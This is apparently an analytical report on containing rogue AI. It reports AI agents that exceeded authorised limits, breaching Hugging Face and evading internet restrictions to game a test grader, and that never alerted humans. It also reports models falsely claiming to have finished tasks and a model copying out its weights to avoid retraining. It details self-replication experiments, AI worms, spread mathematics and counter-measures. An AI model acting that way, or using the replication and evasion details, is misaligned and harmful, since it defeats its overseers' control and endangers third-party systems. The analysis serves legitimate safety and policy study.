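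Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They worried that reading about agents that helped one another might make Sol more inclined to cover for them. This concern also applies to anyone who uses copies of a model to monitor other copies. Mozilla could run a test for each flaw that a model reported, but fully checking a summary of a million words of transcript requires reading the transcript. Still, the investigators could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. They got a useful but fallible account of the attack, and most defenders should probably expect the same.

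OpenAI replies that customers get a better-behaved system than the one in its tests. In preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. If that is right, a defender could remove the hacking filters and keep most of the good behaviour. But small risks add up across many agents. Reducing the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face by a factor of 100 would still leave seven. In the actual attack, a single agent both found the working credentials and discovered the first way to extract data from the servers.

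The Hugging Face break-in was one of several such incidents. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator control of part of OpenAI's systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

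OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits again on 20 September, when one in a training run got round restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Days later it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

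OpenAI reacted faster this time than in June, and withholding an unreliable model is the right decision. But withholding it also hurts defenders, who need tools to search code and investigate break-ins, and so have little use for a model that its developer won't run with tools. Suppose the best open-weight model trails the frontier by L months, and the best model defenders can obtain and trust trails it by k months. Their lead over someone with the open model is then L − k months. If open models are five months behind and a laboratory holds back its newest system for three, defenders are two months ahead. Hugging Face ended up using an open model for its analysis, so for that job k equalled L and it had no lead.

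### Agents that only wanted to pass

The break-in may be weak evidence of how a rogue system seeking lasting power would behave, because these agents were after a test score. Wijk and colleagues had the motives of 100 agents classified as they joined the attack, and 97 showed interest in the grader or its code. OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Some agents deliberately ruined their own runs to gather information for the rest, which a system trying to survive would be unlikely to do. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

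This is a good reason not to treat the case as a rehearsal for a takeover. A system trying to persist would have tried to stay hidden and keep running after the test ended, and the investigation contains hardly any evidence on how well these models could do either. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigators of such incidents should ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI.

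But even to pass a test, the agents acquired internet access, other people's credentials and control of servers, and 66 of the 100 were classified as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials for general use. A system with larger ambitions would seek the same things. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

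The transcripts released to investigators show that the agents knew what they were doing, although Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the test server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

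## Experiments in which open-weight models copied themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. Stopping a system that had copied itself to other people's computers would require finding and switching off every copy. In 2026 two groups of researchers tested whether open-weight models could copy themselves to other computers on their own, and under easy conditions the models could. The results are relevant to the premise that a weaker rogue system loses.

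### What replication takes

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI in 2025, identifies four abilities that a model would need to replicate on the internet. The model must obtain its own weights, get money or computers, install a working copy of itself on the computers, and then keep its access and stay out of human control for a long time.

An open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can easily obtain its own weights, because anyone, or any agent with an internet connection, can download them. A closed model would have to take its weights out of a guarded laboratory.

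AISI tested the four abilities with 20 evaluations, made up of 86 tasks. In one evaluation, the model had to open an account with a cloud provider, which included passing simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it had to get past a simple identity check like those banks use. In a third, it had to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and AISI tested whether the copy could do the same.

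Seven frontier models took the tests. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. This threshold is low, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts meets it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52). The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to set up lasting installations.

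A lack of ability may not explain all of the failures. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

Models improved quickly on these tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were still weakest at installing themselves and persisting, the two abilities that determine whether a rogue system lasts.

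RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately, so a model could do well on each and still fail to combine them. A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and only one try, would pass all four 13 per cent of the time. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

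### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested several parts of self-replication together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In each, an agent had to break into a machine that ran a deliberately vulnerable website, then install a complete working model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. Nobody helped the agent after the first instruction.

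The researchers made much of the job easy. They gave the agent the address of a target that already had suitable processors, so it didn't have to find or pay for a computer. The agent also didn't have to hide.

The open models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

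| Model | Access | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
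| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single A100, a data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It did better than every closed model from 2025 and as well as GPT-5.4, which had come out two months before the study. Opus 4.6 was still far ahead. But a year after Opus 4 came out, anyone with a single A100 could run a model that did better than Opus 4 on this test.

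The samples are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 22 to 47 per cent for its success rate.

The comparison with Opus 4 also needs care, because Opus 4 was better at hacking. It gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, whereas Qwen3.6-27B did so in 28 of 48. Opus 4 usually failed at the next step, which was moving the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B's weights, and Qwen3.6-27B had a much smaller model to move. Qwen3.5-122B is a fairer match because it copied the same files as the closed models, and it still did better than Opus 4 and GPT-5. However, it could hand the copying over to a second agent with a fresh memory, while the closed models had to do everything in one session. The experiment shows that small open models can now hack a target and copy themselves to it, but not that they are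 better at hacking than the previous year's frontier models.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for the open models, since their users can train refusals away. But it inflates the score of GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs and would score 15 per cent if refusals counted as failures.

Small models are also improving without getting bigger. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but its successor, which has the same number of parameters, produced one in 13 per cent of runs.

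### Copies that make copies

A copy can spread further only if it can copy itself. Air and colleagues saved some of the copies that Qwen3.5-122B had installed and launched an attack from each on a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at this second step and 6 of 94 at the third. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent and then 6 per cent.

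The copies usually succeeded in breaking in, gaining full control of the target in 94 per cent of runs at the second step and 96 per cent at the third. The most common failure was that the agent then never started the second agent that was meant to do the copying, which happened in more than half of the runs that got this far. Other runs failed later, in moving the weights or getting the model to run. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

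The researchers also ran a chain of copies outside their usual test environment. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when they ended the experiment. One demonstration can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the steps can follow one another without human help.

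In a few runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on, though nobody had suggested this. An open-weight model can therefore copy itself to a new machine without transferring its weights from the old one.

### A worm that plans its attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they use stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They don't name the model, but they say it came out in 2025 and fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They also withheld much of their method so that criminals can't reuse it.

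They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days each time. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. On average, the worm identified the right weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines. The longest chains of copies were seven generations long.

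Clark, in *Import AI 467*, estimates that a full attack succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. He multiplied the success rates of the three stages: roughly 80 per cent for finding the weakness, 53 per cent for exploiting it and 88 per cent for installing a copy. The 53 per cent figure gives every machine equal weight. Guan and colleagues also report a rate of 44 per cent over all attempts at exploitation. Using that rate, the overall figure would be 39 per cent if the rate includes attempts that had missed the weakness, and 32 per cent if it doesn't.

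The worm reached more of the network than these rates suggest because when one copy failed on a machine, others tried again. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 75 per cent of the time, so a low success rate per attempt does little to protect a machine that stays exposed.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up descriptions of these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An old model can therefore keep learning about new flaws as long as people publish them, which makes quick patching more urgent.

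Unlike Palisade's, most of the worm's copies relied on a shared group of processors outside the simulated network to run the model, and would have been useless without that connection. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers that could have run the model themselves. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up a working model on real processors when given the administrator passwords, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

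### How easy the tests were

The most common criticism is that the targets were too weak. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" in a remark to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Each of Palisade's websites had one simple flaw and gave access to login details for the machine underneath, which Air and colleagues admit is rare on real websites. Guan and colleagues accept that a real company would have well-protected machines among the vulnerable ones, and neither study had active defenders.

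Air and colleagues reply that models' ability to break in is advancing anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. The Firefox attacks support the first point, since GLM-5.3 got past the defences of a complete, current browser. But GLM-5.3 is nearly 30 times the size of Qwen3.6-27B. Nobody has yet shown that a single open model can both beat real defences and run on hardware that is easy to find.

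Guan and colleagues say they left out anything that would help the worm avoid detection because they wanted to measure its reasoning. A company that monitors its network would probably have noticed their version. A criminal's version would be harder to detect, but their experiment can't show how much harder.

A different objection is that the researchers told the models to replicate, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues agree that they measured the models' ability to replicate, not their propensity to do so. The objection matters little if the worry is misuse, because a user can give the same instruction.

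The objection is stronger against loss of control. Air and colleagues answer it with an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. They also argue that developers are training agents for increasingly long tasks, and that an agent does better at a long task if nobody switches it off. The Hugging Face break-in makes the second argument more believable. To pass a test, those agents took over servers and credentials without anyone telling them to.

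A model's size may also make copying it easier to detect. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that copying a large language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm, and other experts in the article expect such transfers to stand out on a monitored network. Air and colleagues respond that large downloads are routine wherever people run AI models. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. That comparison probably overstates the attacker's advantage, because most intruders don't occupy an expensive processor around the clock, and its owner would soon notice that their own work had slowed down.

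Neither paper reports an open model surviving this way outside a test. The nearest case that Live Science mentions is an experimental agent that, according to researchers linked to Alibaba, left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. It was acquiring resources but not copying itself. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because many people who run open models keep no records that would reveal one.

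### When a population of copies grows

Whether a rogue population grows depends on how many successors each copy makes before somebody removes it. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a working copy, and n the number of attempts a copy makes before its removal. The average number of successors is then

R = n × p

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent, three attempts only replace the original copy, so growth requires at least four. With four attempts, R is 1.33, and one copy would become about 18 after ten generations. At the rates Qwen3.5-122B achieved over three steps, a copy would need six attempts at the first step, 12 at the second and 16 at the third.

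An average above 1 does not guarantee survival, because the first few copies may all fail to replicate. If each copy makes four independent attempts, each with a 33 per cent chance of success, a single copy's line still dies out about 43 per cent of the time. If ten copies start separately, their lines would almost never all die out.

Defenders can reduce p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by fixing flaws and separating networks, and can reduce n, the number of attempts, by detecting copies sooner. The table shows R if a copy makes one attempt an hour.

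| Chance per attempt | Removed after 4 hours | Removed after 1 day | Removed after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.3 | 8 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

The effects of the two kinds of defence multiply, so a tenfold reduction in both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the time taken to remove a copy cuts R by a factor of 100. To stop the population from growing, the chance of success per attempt has to be below about 0.4 per cent if companies take ten days to remove a copy, or about 4 per cent if they take one day. Companies also have to fix the flaw that let the copy in, or another copy can use it.

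In the real world, p also has to include the chance of finding a suitable machine, which Air and colleagues think would be the main bottleneck. If only one reachable machine in 100 had both a usable flaw and a large enough processor, p would fall from 33 per cent to 0.33 per cent, and a successful copy would take more than 300 attempts on average. Many of those attempts would be quick, though, because the agent could skip unsuitable machines.

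Palisade's public simulator leaves this problem out. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, with an unlimited supply of targets, the simulated Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit, and it must be one, because growth at that rate would soon exhaust the supply of processors. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years. At one processor per copy, the simulated population would use them all within a day.

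The worm spread much more slowly. The number of copies grew roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, even though nobody was removing them. This was partly because the network was small and the worm infected the easiest machines first. The worm may also have been short of processors, since each run could process only about ten requests to the model at a time.

### Conficker, or survival without catastrophe

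From November 2008 the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers, although a month earlier Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it first used. The worm was a simple program, far smaller than a megabyte, and could not plan. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to fight it, and Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information about its makers. The defenders had better technology, more money and more people, but years later hundreds of thousands of machines still carried the worm because nobody had updated or cleaned them.

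Conficker therefore counts against the premise that strength relative to the defenders decides the outcome, at least if the outcome is survival. The worm survived because the defenders couldn't reach every neglected computer, not because they lacked the skill to defeat it.

But how long a worm lasts is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Conficker survived without causing a catastrophe. The working group blocked many of the addresses from which infected machines fetched instructions, and most of those machines then did very little. NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017, according to Guan and colleagues, and did most of it within days.

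Unlike Conficker, a population of AI copies would not need instructions from outside, so blocking addresses would not leave it idle. It also could not run unnoticed on an old office computer, as Conficker could, because every independent copy needs a powerful processor with enough memory for the model.

That requirement is much harder for the more dangerous models to meet. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would fill ten 80-gigabyte processors and Kimi K3's would fill 35, and both models would need more memory to run. The models that can spread most easily are therefore the less capable ones. According to Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that a rogue AI able to copy itself to thousands of computers would soon be impossible to shut down. This may become true of a small model before long, but thousands of copies of a model like Kimi K3 would require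 tens of thousands of data-centre processors, whose owners would be looking for them.

Copies could avoid the hardware problem by using a model hosted by someone else. Guan and colleagues deliberately barred their worm from using any keys for commercial AI services that it might find on captured machines. With such keys, a copy could run on almost any computer and use a frontier model to plan its attacks. But it would then depend on a company that could cancel the key, and it would lose the main advantage of open weights.

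A rogue copy could also rent a processor instead of stealing one. An A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, which a copy competent at fraud could probably cover. In AISI's tests, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

Competition from stronger systems could make renting processors unaffordable for a weaker copy. Clark summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing will become more expensive as models improve, because each processor will earn more. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, Patel reckons, that processor should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. A weaker copy could not earn enough to pay that rent. This gives some support to Buck Shlegeris's argument that a rogue system has to compete with rivals for money and computers. The rental price wouldn't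 matter to a system that stole a processor, though owners would guard their processors better if each could be rented out for $250,000 a year.

Surviving copies would matter more if they could improve themselves. In a few cases, the worm rewrote its own code to get past local security controls, although Guan and colleagues had not asked it to. Training a better model is far harder. Z.ai needed an experienced team and a great deal of computing power to turn GLM-5.2's base into GLM-5.3. Even frontier models are poor at original research. Clark describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. It handled the engineering well, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of its results. Two papers are a small sample, but a scattered group of much weaker models on stolen processors would presumably do worse.

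However, the copies would not have to do any research themselves to improve. An agent that can download its own weights from Hugging Face can also download a newer model. A rogue system with firm goals might avoid upgrading because the new model might not share them, but a worm built only to spread would have no such reason. As long as developers kept publishing better models that fitted the same hardware, a population of these worms could upgrade with each release. Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that a year's lag makes open models irrelevant assumes that a system stays the same while the frontier advances, but this population would stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier.

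## RAND's work on a rogue AI spread across many countries

In Palisade's demonstration, an open-weight model spread to machines in four countries in under three hours. To remove a system like that, defenders would have to act on computers they don't own, in places where their own laws don't apply. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published two studies of what the US government could do in such a crisis. Both examine whether defenders can reach a rogue system wherever it runs.

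### A simulated National Security Council

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

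The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

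The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. It would be hard for a government to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

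Waiting for better evidence was also risky. The players favoured more aggressive action because they feared further attacks and did not know whether any would come. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These steps would limit the damage at home but would not remove the agents from computers abroad.

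In the exercise, the players learn what is behind the attack after a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed nine days from the start to identify the source of the break-in involving them, and a rogue system built on open weights could be harder to trace. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so even if investigators established that the agents ran on it, they would not know who had started the agents or whether anybody still controlled them. That gap would matter because the players wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate before choosing a response.

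In all four runs, the players wanted to switch off the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could. They had no detailed list of vulnerable systems, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that officials would need to organise a response. Smith and colleagues report in RAND's online summary that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

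Some of this pessimism comes from the scenario. By the second half, the agents are already everywhere, and the players have not had months of warning to prepare. In every run, some players wanted plans for quickly developing AI to defend networks, so they did not start with a stronger model ready to use. The exercise therefore tests a government without the preparation that the capability-lag argument assumes.

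RAND does not present the scenario as a forecast. Rich Girven, who describes RAND's 52 runs of nine such scenarios, says the goal is preparedness. Smith and colleagues do not claim that the tools their players asked for would work, but suggest repeating the exercise with some of them, such as rapid attribution, to find out how much they help.

### Three options with global reach

The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who also worked on the exercise, examines the more drastic options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that a rogue AI is spreading worldwide, can survive without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers three measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone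 and at short notice.

One way to try to wreck the computers running the AI would be to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground. The explosion would send out a very fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components in many devices.

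The computers might survive, because buildings block much of the pulse. Metal walls without windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, so the same wire would pick up 50 volts. Large data centres may be especially well shielded. The only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off. Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

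The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, he thinks they would do better to cut off those centres' power.

**A global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

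| Method | Intended effect | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data | Most of the internet becomes unreachable | Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes |
| Shut down the root servers, on which the system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends | Most name lookups fail after about a day | The AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly |
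| Disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | Most traffic slows or stops | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Vermeer thinks the root servers may be the easiest target. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But he points out that a capable AI may not need website names the way people do.

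An internet shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industry. It would contain the AI, but any copy with its own weights and processor would keep running in isolation until somebody removed it. Defenders would have to organise the removal without the internet, and software makers such as Mozilla could no longer send out fixes for the flaws that had let the AI in.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative.

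### What a stronger AI would need

Vermeer is hopeful mainly because a hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. This supports the premise that a weaker rogue system loses. If both sides were searching the same software for flaws, the one with far more computing power would probably find more of them.

But Vermeer also sees a conflict between making a hunter effective and keeping it under control. It would need enough independence to pursue an adaptable rogue AI through unfamiliar systems, and the limits needed to control it might make it lose. A hunter would have to stay within its authorised limits more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra did, because it would be deleting software on other people's computers.

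The hunter would also need a way into those computers. If an owner gives it an administrator's password, it may not have to be better at hacking than the rogue. The owner might not even need the hunter, and could wipe the machine and start again, much as Hugging Face rebuilt its servers. Being more capable than the rogue matters most when the hunter doesn't have the owner's permission, because it then has to break in, and the rogue may already have patched the security holes.

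Breaking in without permission would create new problems. Like RAND's players, a government that found an unknown AI spreading through its networks might not know whether it was the rogue, an American AI sent to hunt it, or an American attack. Washington could explain in advance, but then it would be relying on the diplomacy that acting alone was supposed to make unnecessary.

A stronger, specialised AI would make the pulse and the shutdown unnecessary if it could get into every affected machine and its operators could trust it there. Vermeer doesn't assume that these conditions would hold. He imagines using the specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. A problem with this order is that the shutdown would also stop the specialised AI from moving between machines. If that AI failed, the other two options would be no more likely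 to work than before.

### Ordinary removal across borders

Vermeer doubts that existing technical tools would reliably defeat a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. But he does not claim that such an AI is likely to appear, or that ordinary measures would fail against a less extreme one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting the power to a data centre, and says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He also thinks countries could respond much better if they planned together beforehand.

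A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends, among other things, better security for model weights. That could keep a closed model from spreading, but it can't help with weights that are already public.

Police and security researchers already remove hostile software from computers in many countries, and their campaign against PlugX gives some idea of how well this works. The US Justice Department says hackers backed by China have used PlugX. One version is a worm that spreads on USB sticks. In 2023 researchers at the security company Sekoia took over a server that sent commands to infected computers. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that its internet address cost $7 to take over. In six months they saw 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contact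 the server, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day.

Sekoia could have sent the infected computers a command to delete the worm. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* explains that doing this in other countries raised legal problems, so Sekoia left the decision to their police and national response teams. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing the worm remotely, and ten went ahead. Sekoia took a week to build the website for running these operations. The campaign sent removal commands to 5,539 IP addresses, about 6 per cent of the number Aimé and Meslay had seen on a typical day. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different periods and one address can serve several computers.

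More countries might not have been necessary. About 15 accounted for over 80 per cent of the infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, so an agreement among their governments would have covered most of the problem.

The FBI removed PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine warrants, according to Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025). The first warrant came in August 2024, at least seven months after Sekoia took over the server. That delay was at least as long as most estimates of the capability lag, even though the technical part of the job was easy. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant covers only "computers in the United States", so the FBI did not clean computers abroad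 despite having a working removal command.

Removing PlugX was easy because French police controlled the malware's servers and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, Courthouse News reports. Even so, the command could not reach computers that were offline or USB sticks that nobody had plugged in. A rogue AI would probably have no such command, and its copies might not receive commands from a central server. Defenders would have to clean each machine separately, and the AI might resist.

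Resistance does not always succeed. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes an operation against a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices in the United States and elsewhere. Hackers working for the Chinese state ran the network and tried to stop the FBI, but failed. They lost control of the network, though disrupting a network does not mean cleaning every device in it.

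Network operators can also cut off infected customers. A reader commenting on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) objected that this would disconnect every device in a home and leave the computer infected and able to reconnect through another network. The objection is strongest for laptops, which can switch networks more easily than a rack of processors in a data centre.

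A capable rogue AI would be easier to remove than PlugX in one respect. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre processors, so defenders would have far fewer owners to contact, and a cloud provider that found a copy on its machines could switch it off without hacking anything. This would help less against small models, which need fewer processors.

AI developers are building faster ways to stop their own agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI can monitor and pause agents only on computers it controls. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that won't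 run without a valid licence, which could also stop agents on computers outside the developer's control. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build this feature into all of them, and chips already in use without it would keep working.

Owners can also protect their machines without waiting for foreign governments. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if society could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, even open-source AI would no longer be an existential risk. The capability lag would then be irrelevant, but hospitals and local utilities would have to be as well defended as Firefox.

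An incomplete cleanup may not last. Suppose a rogue population has 10,000 copies and doubles every week, and cooperating countries remove 95 per cent of them at once. The remaining 500 would grow back to more than 10,000 within five weeks unless owners had fixed the flaws that let the copies spread or defenders had removed them. All 500 could be in one country that lacked the means to remove them or refused to try.

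## A misaligned system that another state shelters

Suppose a small authoritarian state downloads a near-frontier model such as Kimi K3 and runs it on its own processors. The state trains away the model's refusals and uses copies in its tax office, police force and hacking unit. One copy begins to pursue its own goals, hides more copies of itself on government machines, and uses the hacking unit's tools to break into computers abroad.

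The rulers might realise they had lost control and say nothing, because admitting it would make them look weak or invite an attack. Or they might think the system was loyal, because it brings in money and uncovers plots against them, and the break-ins look like good work by the hacking unit. In both cases they would turn down outside help. The second case is worse, because rulers who trust the system will protect it instead of trying to fix the problem.

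American policy relies heavily on having the stronger models. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called American laboratories "our shield against SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent was talking about foreign models and cyberattacks. A lead may well help protect American networks, but it doesn't give anyone a way to switch off a system in another country's data centre.

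### Why a stronger defender might not act

Foreign governments might not know anything was wrong. OpenAI overlooked about six weeks of signs on its own computers, where it had full records. Outsiders would see only the break-ins, which would look like ordinary state hacking. They might even blame the wrong state. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods.

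Investigators would need records of the system's orders and actions to tell whether it had gone rogue or was following orders, and the state would hold those records. Examining the public version of Kimi K3 wouldn't settle the question, because the state had retrained its copy.

The law also limits what a state can do about a system in another country. The FBI's warrant for removing PlugX covered only computers in the United States. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Bombing a data centre plainly counts as force, though lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack does.

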